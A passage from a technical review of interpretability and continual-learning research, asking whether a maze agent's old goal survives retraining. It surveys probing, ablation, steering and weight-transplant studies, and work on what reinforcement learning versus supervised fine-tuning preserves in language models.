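These classifiers retain the information but largely lose the old behaviour. The maze agent retains the behaviour too, so some working connection from blue to movement must remain. Testing a probe trained before the second stage could help explain how that connection survived. If the probe still works, the second stage may have left the encoding of blue unchanged, as the *no corrective pressure* explanation predicts. If only a probe trained afterwards works, the encoding has changed and the later layers must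 still respond to it appropriately. That would be easier to explain if blue diamonds and red crosses shared directions, because training on red crosses would then keep those directions connected to movement.

### Features the task does not need

Decoding blue with a probe would be weak evidence that the network retained it, because blue may also be decodable from a network that was never trained on it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested this in *What shapes feature representations?* with pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks to classify the pictures by one property while the other two varied independently, then fitted probes for all three.

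In an untrained AlexNet, an older image network, a probe could identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Shape was harder to decode, and texture harder still, but the probe's accuracy on both was well above chance. Training the network on a task made the property that the task required easier to decode, unless the probe already identified it perfectly. The other two properties became harder to decode, though accuracy stayed above chance.

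In these pictures, the irrelevant properties kept varying during training, so ignoring them could help the network generalise. But the maze has no blue objects in the red-cross stage, so suppressing blue helps the network less there.

In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave networks lists of ones and zeros that contained an easy feature and a hard one. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one depended on a nonlinear combination of inputs. Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was irrelevant to the right answer, but could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it.

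Blue is very easy to detect in the maze because it has its own colour channel, so a probe for diamonds may be more informative than one for blue. Either probe's accuracy needs to be compared with that of probes on an untrained network and on an agent trained only on red crosses.

Similarity scores also need baselines. Hermann and Lampinen compared networks by checking whether they treated the same pairs of pictures as alike. Two networks trained to classify shape scored 0.624, while two untrained networks scored 0.619. Networks trained on one property were also more similar to untrained networks than to networks trained on another property. Some of the overlap between an agent's old and new goals could therefore come from the network's design and starting weights.

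### Features learned first

The order of learning can also affect how prominent a feature is. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured prominence as the share of the variation in a layer's activations that a feature's value can predict. In the two-unit example, blue accounts for 90% of the variation when unit 1 is ±3 and unit 2 is ±1. It accounts for only 10% when unit 1 is ±1 and unit 2 is ±3, although the sign of unit 1 identifies blue perfectly in both cases.

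In one experiment, small networks learned to report two features of 32 binary inputs perfectly. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer than the hard one did. Its contribution kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard feature.

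Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first to separate the effect of difficulty from that of learning order. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. A network can compute the hard feature in several ways, so they also measured the variation due to any pattern in the hard feature's four inputs. By this measure, learning the hard feature first closed the gap. Lampinen et al. (2025) likewise conclude in *Representation biases* that learning order explains only part of the difference between easy and hard features.

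These networks still had to output the first feature after they began learning the second, whereas the maze agent stops earning reward for reaching blue diamonds. The experiments therefore don't show that an abandoned goal stays prominent, but they do show why prominence is a poor measure of an agent's preferences. Blue could dominate the 512 units because the agent learned it first or because it is easy to detect, while a much weaker signal for crosses controls most of the agent's moves. CKA and methods that keep only the directions with the most variation would both give too much weight to blue.

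### Shared subspaces in networks and people

The most direct evidence on shared representations comes from *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught 305 people, and a small neural network matched to each person, where six imaginary plants grew on a ring in summer and winter. The winter location was always a fixed angle from the summer one, such as 120 degrees clockwise. The learners then studied six new plants. For some learners the angle stayed the same, while for others it shifted by 30 or 180 degrees. The researchers then retested everyone on the original plants.

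The networks had two linear layers. After training, the researchers measured the principal angle between the two-dimensional subspaces for the old and new plants.

| Rule for the new plants | Angle between subspaces | Rule applied to the old plants at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0° | The shared rule |
| Shifted by 30° | 0° | The new rule |
| Shifted by 180° | 90° | The old rule |

When the rule shifted by 30 degrees, the networks adapted their existing representation. They learned the new plants quickly but lost the old rule. When it shifted by 180 degrees, learning stalled at first, and then the networks formed a second subspace and kept the old rule.

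The size of the starting weights also greatly affected how much networks shared between the same training tasks. The networks in the table started with small weights, which encourage rich learning, where internal features change substantially. With the 30-degree shift, their subspaces were 0.49 degrees apart on average, and they always applied the new rule to the old plants. Networks with large starting weights, which encourage lazy learning, had subspaces about 75 degrees apart and applied the new rule to the old plants with a probability of 0.20. However, they adapted less well when the new plants first appeared.

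People also confused the rules more often after a 30-degree shift than after a 180-degree shift. Among those with the smaller shift who learned the new rule, 47.5% then applied it to the old plants. This group had adapted better to the new plants but was worse at remembering individual summer locations. Holton and colleagues did not record brain activity, so they could not check whether these people used overlapping representations. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports related evidence, from a neural network and the human brain, of interference between tasks with similar but not identical dimensions.

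The maze agent's attraction to blue could survive whether the angle between its goals is 0 degrees or 90, so these results don't show that it depends on separate pathways. Sharing a subspace did harm only when the new task required a different response. When the rule stayed the same, the networks used a single subspace for both sets of plants and had nothing to unlearn. Blue diamonds and red crosses also call for the same response, which is to approach the object.

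Reward recovers quickly in Brown and Young's training curves. This fits the idea that the agents share something between goals, since an agent that can already navigate only has to connect a new object to that ability. But the quick recovery is weak evidence about whether blue and red themselves share a representation.

### Probing agents that pursue goals

The experiments so far used networks that learned from correct answers. None trained an agent by reinforcement learning and then changed its reward. Two recent studies probed models in grid worlds, but neither used probes to track an old goal through retraining on a new one.

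In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model, as it navigated a grid described in text. They could decode a rough map that included the locations of the agent and the goal, but the model encoded it nonlinearly. Before the model reasoned, its activations preserved more information about the layout and later moves, and afterwards they were more focused on the next move. A linear probe could therefore miss an old goal because the network stores it nonlinearly, or because the researcher recorded the activations at the wrong moment.

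In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the moves of agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. The transformer never received labels for the locations, but linear probes could identify which one an agent was heading for. Probe accuracy rose until the middle layers and stayed high through the last layer.

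The researchers then trained small linear controllers to steer the model towards a chosen location by modifying its activations. Activating these controllers in the right order let the model complete longer sequences than it had seen in training. The controllers worked best in the middle layers, even though the destination was just as easy to decode in the later ones. The model may already have turned the destination into particular moves by the later layers, so changing the remaining information about it has less effect.

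So the layer where a probe detects blue most accurately may not be the best place to change the maze agent's attraction to blue.

### Shared navigation, separate colours

The evidence for a shared representation is strongest in the early layers, since freezing them hardly affected learning of a second image task. It is weaker in the later layers, because an agent could keep its old preference whether the 512-unit layer encodes blue diamonds and red crosses in one subspace or in two.

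The old and new goals seem most likely to share a representation of position but not of colour. The agent needs to know where an object is whether it is blue or red, and it has no reason to relearn this in the second stage. It can detect the colours separately because they arrive in different channels. In that case, the subspaces for the two goals should have at least one principal angle near 0 degrees, for position, and another nearer 90 degrees, for colour. Averaging the angles would hide this difference.

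Neither result would be conclusive without a baseline. Two random directions in a 512-unit layer are usually within about 5 degrees of perpendicular, so an angle near 90 degrees doesn't show that training separated the goals. A small angle can be misleading too, because every maze contains walls and an agent, which the network has to represent whatever the goal is. A fair comparison would use pairs of pictures that differ only in the object, and subtract one picture's activations from the other's.

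Even a shared direction for an object's position might not control the agent's moves. To find out, a researcher would have to remove that direction from the activations and see how the agent's behaviour changes.

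## Ablations and weight transplants in small networks

Researchers can edit a network's activations, delete some of its weights, or transplant weights from another network. Few have done any of this with agents, and the most detailed study concerns an agent whose goal never changed.

### Channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained. The agent is a mouse in a maze, rewarded for reaching cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. The agent learned both attractions in a single training stage, so this isn't a test of what survives a change of goal. The paper's methods would also work on an agent trained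 on one goal and then another.

The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. Each layer produces a set of channels, which are grids of numbers that show where in the picture a filter responds. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels by eye and found eleven that were most active where the cheese was.

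They then tested whether the network uses these eleven channels. While the network processed one maze, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when both mazes have the cheese in the same place. The researchers measured the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed that move in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the location of the cheese, but other information in them also has an effect.

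Another measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the second maze was chosen at random and by 0.88% when its cheese was in the same place. Swapping eleven other channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60% respectively. The average can be small even if the probabilities change a lot at the few squares where the agent has to choose, but Mini and colleagues accept that the numbers are lower than one would expect if their account were entirely accurate.

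They could also steer the agent. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze, even when there was cheese elsewhere. To measure this, they multiplied the probabilities of the t moves on the direct path to the target and took the t-th root:

P = (π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_t | s_t))^(1/t)

In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole path only 1.3% of the time, so the control is far from complete. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese, much as the CoinRun agent had several ways of detecting buzzsaws.

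The researchers made a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector from the agent's activations made it much less likely to go to the cheese. In many mazes, the agent then behaved just as it did when the cheese was hidden, so the edit probably stopped the network from detecting the cheese and left its attraction to cheese intact. Similarly, deleting the channels that respond to blue might stop the blue-seeking agent from going to blue objects without revealing where the network stores that preference.

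Adding a second vector, based on how far the maze extended towards the top-right corner, made the agent more likely to go there. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, so the agent's attractions to the cheese and to the corner seem to depend at least partly on different directions in the same layer.

The choice of layer also matters. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined another of the maze agents from Langosco and colleagues. In the early layers they found channels that responded to walls, to paths and, a little later, to the area around the mouse, but none that responded only to the cheese. They judged the channels by eye, so they could have missed a response to the cheese spread over many channels.

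### Counting one letter, then another

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) changed the task partway through training, but their networks learned from correct answers instead of rewards. They used a transformer with about 3 million weights. Each input named a task, such as counting the letter a, and then gave a string of letters from an artificial grammar. The network had to report how often the letter occurred in the last 40 positions. They trained it for up to 200,000 updates on several counting and position tasks, then for 10,000 updates on counting b alone.

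The researchers added a shortcut to some of the second-stage data by making each string contain exactly one more b than a. A network that can already count a then doesn't need to learn to count b. If f(x) is the number of a's in string x, it can answer with

g(f(x)), where g(n) = n + 1

Jain and colleagues call g a *wrapper*, a small transformation on top of an existing ability. The wrapper gives 8 for a string with seven a's and eight b's, which is right, but also for a string with seven a's and three b's, which is wrong. Strings that break the rule therefore show whether a network has learned to count b's.

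For some networks, only one counting task in a thousand in the first stage asked for b, and they began the second stage with 27.1% accuracy on it. After training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on strings that all followed the rule, they scored 100% on new strings that followed it and 0% on strings that did not. On strings that did not follow the rule, their accuracy at counting a fell from 100% to 17.5%. The networks had neither lost the old skill nor gained a new one, although someone judging by their answers alone would conclude that they had done both.

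### Recovering the old skill

To find the wrapper, the researchers looked for the parts of the network that most interfered with counting a. If L is the loss on the old task, setting a weight w to zero changes L by roughly

−w · ∂L/∂w

Removing the weights with the largest values of w · ∂L/∂w should therefore help most. When the second stage had used a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons (here, rows of a weight matrix) restored the network's ability to count a. Its performance on the second task fell at the same time.

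Ablation usually shows which parts of a network an ability needs. Here it restored an ability, which would be hard to explain if the second stage had overwritten the weights that count *a*. But the method uses the correct answers to the old task to choose what to remove, so that choice alone should produce some improvement. Testing the method on a network that had never learned to count *a* would show how much.

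A second version of the experiment used Tracr, a tool that converts a written program into the weights of a transformer, so the researchers knew exactly how the network counted "a" before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on data with the shortcut, removing a single weight improved accuracy at counting "a" by over 60%. The network still gave a range of answers after the removal, which rules out the trivial explanation that it had switched to the most common count.

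Linear probes supported the same conclusion. In most of the fine-tuned transformers, a probe could predict the number of a's from the intermediate layers about as accurately as before the second stage. Accuracy dropped only in networks whose first-stage data rarely included b and whose second stage used the higher of the two learning rates tested.

Jain and colleagues also trained the networks to count a again and measured how long this took. Networks that had often practised counting b in the first stage recovered within 100 to 1,000 updates. Those that had rarely practised it needed about 3,000. A network that had first learned to count b and then learned to count a needed 4,500, and managed it only at a higher learning rate. The first group's quick recovery is good evidence that the old skill was still there. In the second group, where the wrapper explanation matters most, relearning took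 only about a third fewer updates, so relearning speed alone would be weak evidence. The pruning results are more persuasive because they involve no further training.

### Training against the old skill

In the experiments so far, the networks never had to count a's in the second stage. The researchers also trained networks to give a wrong answer when asked for the number of a's, such as the number of b's. These networks relearned to count a's about as fast as the others, and probes could still recover the number of a's. The training had changed the networks' answers without removing the computation behind them.

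A similar experiment with stories allows a comparison between removing the old behaviour from the data and training against it. Jain and colleagues trained language models with 91 million weights to write children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist. They then tried to remove the ability to write twists in several ways:

- **Filtering:** The model trained only on stories without twists.
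- **Filtering and randomisation:** The stories again had no twists, but some of the instructions asked for one, so the model learned to ignore the request.

When the instructions asked for a twist, a classifier judged that 44% of the resulting stories had one after filtering alone. After filtering and randomisation, the share was 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen a story with a twist. At the paper's other learning rate, the shares were 69% and 12%.

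Filtering corresponds to a second stage with no blue objects in the maze, and randomisation to one where blue objects appear but give no reward. The old behaviour survived much better with filtering, as the *no corrective pressure* explanation predicts. However, the paper describes these scores as noisy, and nearly all are close to a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on a small number of stories.

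The model also kept some ability to write twists in the second case. After 30 updates on stories with twists, the share rose from 12% to 56%, compared with 31% for the model that had never seen twists before. After 300 updates, the shares were 69% and 44%. By 3,000 updates, the difference had disappeared.

If the maze agent is similar, a second training stage in which blue objects are useless might stop it from going to them but leave much of the mechanism for doing so intact. A researcher who measured only the agent's choices would conclude that the feature was gone.

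### Transplanting goals in Craftax

*Searching for Goals* describes an agent whose rewards did change. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Its network is a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained with PPO for a billion steps. In the first stage, the agent earned rewards for a long list of achievements. In the second, which lasted 50 million steps, separate copies each earned rewards for only one thing, such as killing cows.

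Before changing the rewards, the researcher used linear probes to look for the agent's current goal in its activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation. An observation that includes the agent's surroundings and inventory often makes it obvious what a competent player would do next, so a probe can predict this without the network's activations.

The researcher concluded that the agent has no explicit representation of its goals. The probe results alone don't establish this, because the raw observation was already such a good predictor that the activations could do little better. The stronger evidence is that adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. Even so, the agent might represent its goals nonlinearly, or in terms that don't match the researcher's list.

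Probes for blue in the maze agent have the same problem, so a probe given only the picture would be a useful extra baseline.

Transplanting weights worked better. The researcher ranked the weights by how much they had changed in the second stage, then copied the most-changed ones into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much under the new rewards as the fully retrained one. Agents given 1% of the weights from the relevant retrained copy hunted cows, crafted torches or built bridges across water.

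The training method partly explains why so few weights were enough. In the second stage, the researcher heavily penalised changes to the weights. A penalty on absolute changes typically has the form

J(θ) − λ Σ |θᵢ − θᵢ(old)|

where J is the expected reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight then moves away from its old value only if the move raises the reward at a rate greater than λ. The penalty favours solutions that leave most weights alone, even if ordinary training would have changed many of them. The transplants therefore show that a small change is sufficient to redirect the agent, but not that training normally makes a small change.

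The agent already knew how to achieve most of the new goals, because the original game rewards a player the first time they achieve each one. The researcher suggests that fine-tuning on coal, for example, might only strengthen existing habits for gathering coal. The published results measure how much reward the agents collected under the new goals, but not how much of their earlier behaviour survived.

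### Alternating between coloured keys

A more direct test would be to copy the part of a network responsible for collecting blue keys into an agent that collects red ones. If the second agent then collected blue keys, that part would contain something like a goal. One small experiment with purple and blue keys was a first step towards such a transplant, but its published results cover only the training.

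The agent moved around a 4 × 4 grid with a purple key, a blue key, a third key of another colour and a moving obstacle. In one phase, the purple key earned a reward of nearly 1 and any other key earned 0.1. In the next, the blue key earned the high reward. PPO training switched between the two phases after every 15 rounds of collecting experience.

At first, the agent needed more than 15 rounds to do well at either goal. Later, it typically reached an average reward between 0.9 and 0.95 on the current goal by the end of each phase. This happened with all ten random seeds, although performance with some seeds broke down for a few phases before recovering. Training worked only with weight decay and some tuning of other settings.

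The agent relearned each goal faster than it had first learned it, so something useful to both goals must have survived each switch. But after a switch, the agent usually stopped preferring the old key, and its reward for the previous goal fell. Both keys were always present, so the agent lost most of its reward if it kept collecting the old one. The blue-seeking agent never faced this pressure to change.

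Quick relearning doesn't show what the network kept. The network might contain one setting that switches between purple and blue, or a separate set of weights for each colour. Or it might have kept only its ability to move around the grid, and relearned which key to collect each time. The weight transplant could help distinguish these possibilities.

### A preserved base, separate weights or a single slot

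The counting networks are the best evidence that a later training stage can make small changes on top of a preserved base. Jain and colleagues often traced the wrapper to components in the second half of the network. This agrees with the image experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues, where the layers near the output changed most. The Craftax transplants also fit this account, although the penalty on weight changes makes them weaker evidence.

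A wrapper is a form of reuse. The network kept counting a's because that helped it answer the new question, as the legacy feature hypothesis predicts. The maze agent has no such reason to keep pursuing blue. Its two goals also don't conflict, so the second stage of training doesn't need to hide the first goal. In the counting networks, the old skill survived but no longer showed in their behavior, whereas the maze agent still acts on its old preference.

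The Craftax study offers some support for goal-specific weights. Its author concluded that the agent has sets of weights tied to particular goals, rather than a shared set that can be directed at any target. If the blue-seeking agent worked this way, it would have a separate pathway for blue. However, the weights that change most when the reward changes may not be the ones that stored the goal in the original agent.

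A single adjustable slot would hold the network's current target, and the rest of the network would work to reach that target. Channel 55 comes closest to this, because changing one number in it can redirect the mouse. But the mouse sometimes ignores the edited location, other channels also track the cheese, and the mouse's attraction to the corner seems to be partly separate.

Brown and Young's results are also hard to reconcile with a slot that stores one type of object. If training on red crosses replaced "blue diamond" with "red cross" in such a slot, the preference for blue would disappear, but their agents kept both preferences. A slot could still exist if it stored the location of whichever object attracted the agent most, and the strength of each attraction was determined elsewhere.

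*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* provides some evidence for this kind of arrangement. It describes a maze agent that encounters blue, green and red keys and a gem. The researchers recorded the agent's activations on the way to a junction, and at each step they swapped the object at the target location while keeping everything else the same. The same channels responded to all four objects, but the size of the response varied by object.

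If the blue-seeking agent has a channel like this, training in the second stage could strengthen the weights that connect red and cross to the channel without changing the weights for blue. Deleting the channel would then make the agent worse at pursuing both objects, while deleting just the connection from blue would affect only its pursuit of blue.

This is the arrangement that best fits the maze results, but nobody has shown that a network acquired it through a change of goal.

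### Low learning rates and short fine-tuning

Networks in these experiments may keep more of their earlier features than networks usually do. If the second stage of training is short or its updates are small, the weights can't change much, so features learned for the first goal will survive regardless of how much the two goals have in common.

Jain and colleagues repeated the counting experiments at several learning rates, so the results can serve as a check. The table shows accuracy after 10,000 updates on data without the shortcut. In the first stage, 30% of the counting tasks given to "common" networks were on b, compared with 0.1% for "rare" networks.

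| Learning rate | Common: counting a | Common: counting b | Rare: counting a | Rare: counting b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 14.7% | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 97.5% | 100% | 10.2% | 99.8% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 99.8% | 29.0% | 51.8% |

The networks that kept the old skill could already count b, so they had little to learn in the second stage. Even these networks lost the old skill when the learning rate was highest. Networks that had to learn to count b lost most of their accuracy on a at every learning rate, and at the lowest rate they only half learned the new task.

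The length of training mattered too. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, the common networks still counted a correctly 98.9% of the time after 1,000 updates, but only 14.7% of the time after 10,000. They counted b almost perfectly throughout, so the second stage kept eroding the old skill long after they had almost nothing left to learn. As with the robot that forgot how to pull out bolts, interference damaged the skill even though the second stage never required a count of a and so put no corrective pressure on it.

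Low accuracy doesn't prove that the underlying machinery has gone, as the wrapper shows. The Tracr networks give clearer evidence that old machinery can survive when a network learns a new task. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻², a network could count b's but still attended to the a's in its input, and a little retraining at a very low rate restored the old skill. The same retraining did not restore it after fine-tuning at 10⁻¹. At 10⁻³, without the shortcut, the network also kept attending to the a's, but this means little because it scored only 27.2% on counting b's.

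When every string followed the rule, so that the shortcut still worked, the Tracr network continued to attend to the a's even at the highest learning rate. A network is therefore more likely to keep an old computation that still gives correct answers, and a high learning rate doesn't always prevent this.

The objection is therefore partly right, and it limits what we can conclude about the maze agents from these studies. In the main counting experiments, the second stage had 5% as many updates as the first, at a lower learning rate. In Craftax it was also 5% as long, with a penalty on changing the weights. Brown and Young trained their agents for 3 million steps in each stage, without a penalty. This gave training far more time to overwrite the preference for blue, so a brief or gentle second stage doesn't explain why the preference survived. But Lyle and colleagues' work on effective learning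 rates implies that if the weights grew during the first stage, the same learning rate would have changed the network's behaviour less in the second. Comparing the size of the weights at the end of each stage would show whether this happened.

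## Language models trained in several stages

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. Each later stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so researchers can check what later training leaves in place.

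Each new stage replaces the old goal less completely than the switch from blue diamonds to red crosses does. A model rewarded for solving maths problems still has to write readable text, so most of what it learned in pretraining remains useful.

### Sparse autoencoders

Networks often spread one feature over many units, so inspecting units one at a time can miss it. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

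z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step scores every dictionary entry and keeps only the k highest scores. The second step adds up the directions of those entries, weighted by their scores, to rebuild the activations. Training brings the rebuilt activations x̂ as close as possible to the original activations x. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the network's activations, and researchers interpret it by reading the text that gives it a high score. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels, so it can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists known problems with SAEs: entries that never activate, duplicate entries, features that split across several entries, and dictionaries that change with the random seed.

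### One dictionary for the whole of training

Separate SAEs number their entries arbitrarily, so entry 500 in a dictionary made before reinforcement learning has nothing to do with entry 500 in one made afterwards. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solve this with a method called *Fixed-SAE Track*:

1. Save copies of the model at intervals during reinforcement learning.
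2. Record activations from the original model and all the copies, and train a single SAE on all of them together.
3. Freeze the dictionary and use it to encode the activations of each copy.
4. Subtract each feature's average activation in the original model from its average in the final copy. The difference is the feature's drift.

In the main experiment, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained for 600 steps on maths problems. It earned a reward only if it gave the right number in a required format. The dictionary had 12,288 entries, with exactly 32 active at a time.

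Only about ten features changed substantially, and they changed gradually. The features that grew responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that shrank responded more to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting text. The largest drift at layer 6 was 0.013, compared with 0.060 at layer 27, which the researchers studied most closely. The image classifiers studied by Ramasesh and colleagues also changed most near the output.

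The dictionary left 52% of the variation in layer 27's activations unexplained before reinforcement learning and 54% afterwards. The results could therefore miss a feature that appeared or vanished in the unexplained part.

### What steering recovers

To test whether the growing features cause the improvement, Du and colleagues added their directions to the original model's activations:

x′ = x + α Σ d_f

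Here d_f is the direction of feature f, and α sets the strength of the steering. Steering does not change the weights. The table compares its results with those of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering (α = 10) | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

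Du and colleagues say that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. In their table, however, the steered model scores slightly higher than the trained one on every measure, which implies a full recovery. The confidence intervals correspond to a test of about 120 problems, so the steered model's lead in the first column amounts to two problems. Steering in random directions did not produce the same improvement, and doubling the strength of the original steering reduced the score to zero.

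Most of the gain came from formatting. The original model found the right answer to 27.5% of the problems but rarely presented it in a form that earned a reward. Du and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities the model already has.

Two other experiments support this. The first used 29 problems that a related model answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model before reinforcement learning answered all 29 correctly at least once. In the second, a model without reinforcement learning scored 39.6% on school-level maths problems, and 74.8% when the prompt included a few worked examples. This was close to the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved without examples. On a harder set, however, examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning.

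The model in the steering experiment had already been fine-tuned before the study began. The results therefore show what one late stage of training changed, but not how much of the pretrained network remained after all later training.

### Evidence for new and lost features

Longer training improved accuracy as well as formatting. Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps after progress had levelled off, without lowering the learning rate. The share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

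They also found a set of features the model needs for arithmetic. Removing these from a trained model reduced its accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Yet strengthening the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. The trained model kept these features active as it wrote, whereas in the original model they faded. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the model to sustain a computation it could already begin.

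About 28% of the active features changed over the course of training, but this doesn't necessarily mean that training erased any. This SAE always keeps exactly 32 features active, so whenever one enters the active set another has to leave, even if the model could still use it elsewhere.

Testing whether reinforcement learning can create a new feature requires knowing that the feature was absent at the start. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark for this, in which they know the target features in advance, but they report no results from it. They also cite earlier studies from 2025 that disagree. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning favours solutions the model could already produce, while Liu and colleagues found that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. These studies judged the models by their answers, so they don't show whether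 new features had formed.

A model can seem to have lost an ability if it is tested only on its training problems. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average answer to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model had learned to give only the final answer. On new problems, the same model still wrote out full solutions. The counting networks of Jain and colleagues also kept an ability that their answers in training no longer showed.

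### Staying close to the starting model

Reinforcement learning may preserve old features because it makes only the changes that the new reward requires. Shenfeld and colleagues linked forgetting to how far training moves a model's policy, and they also compared models' internal representations. They gave the models random Wikipedia paragraphs and used a variant of centered kernel alignment (CKA) to check whether each model represented the same paragraphs as similar. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although both methods reached similar accuracy on the new task.

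Supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than the other kind of training, although both used the same prompts and neither included the older tasks on which the researchers measured forgetting. Like the robot's loss of its skill with bolts, this shows that old abilities can fade even when training does not correct them.

A small example shows why the two methods differ. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.5, and both A and B are correct. There are many ways to become fully accurate:

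- **Scale up both correct answers:** If A rises to 0.8 and B to 0.2, the KL divergence from the original model is log 2, or 0.69.
- **Always answer B:** The KL divergence is log 10, or 2.30.

Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that always gives B pushes the model towards the second solution. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model already produces, so it favours the first. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully correct policy in a simplified setting with one decision per episode and a reward of 0 or 1. The proof also assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies, which neural networks don't generally form.

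The researchers tested whether reinforcement learning preserved old abilities because the model trained on its own answers or because wrong answers were penalised. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers retained old abilities about as well as standard reinforcement learning. Another method, which used other models' answers and penalised wrong ones, behaved more like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the penalties.

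They found the same pattern in a network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct labels for a 4. It then trained only on the digits. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far its weights had moved. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the protection comes from staying close to the original answers and doesn't depend on using reinforcement learning.

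However, this measure compares policies only on the new task. In mazes with only red crosses, an agent that still pursues blue objects and one that ignores them could behave identically, so both would be equally close to the starting policy. The proof therefore doesn't imply that a preference for blue will survive. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge having no mechanistic explanation for why larger changes on a new task disrupt old knowledge.

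### Unchanged weights

Features from earlier training may also survive because reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the original runs and performed at least as well.

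They traced the effect mainly to training data that resembles the model's own output. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged. Removing the explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the share of unchanged weights only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

Much of the apparent lack of change in most weights comes from the way computers store numbers, so old features may not survive just because training leaves those weights untouched. Language models typically use *bfloat16*, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by roughly 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, the Adam optimiser would need about 20 updates in the same direction to move it that far.

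Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes can accumulate. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the unchanged weights to rounding combined with low learning rates. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained models in the more precise float32 format, the models performed the same but no longer had unchanged weights.

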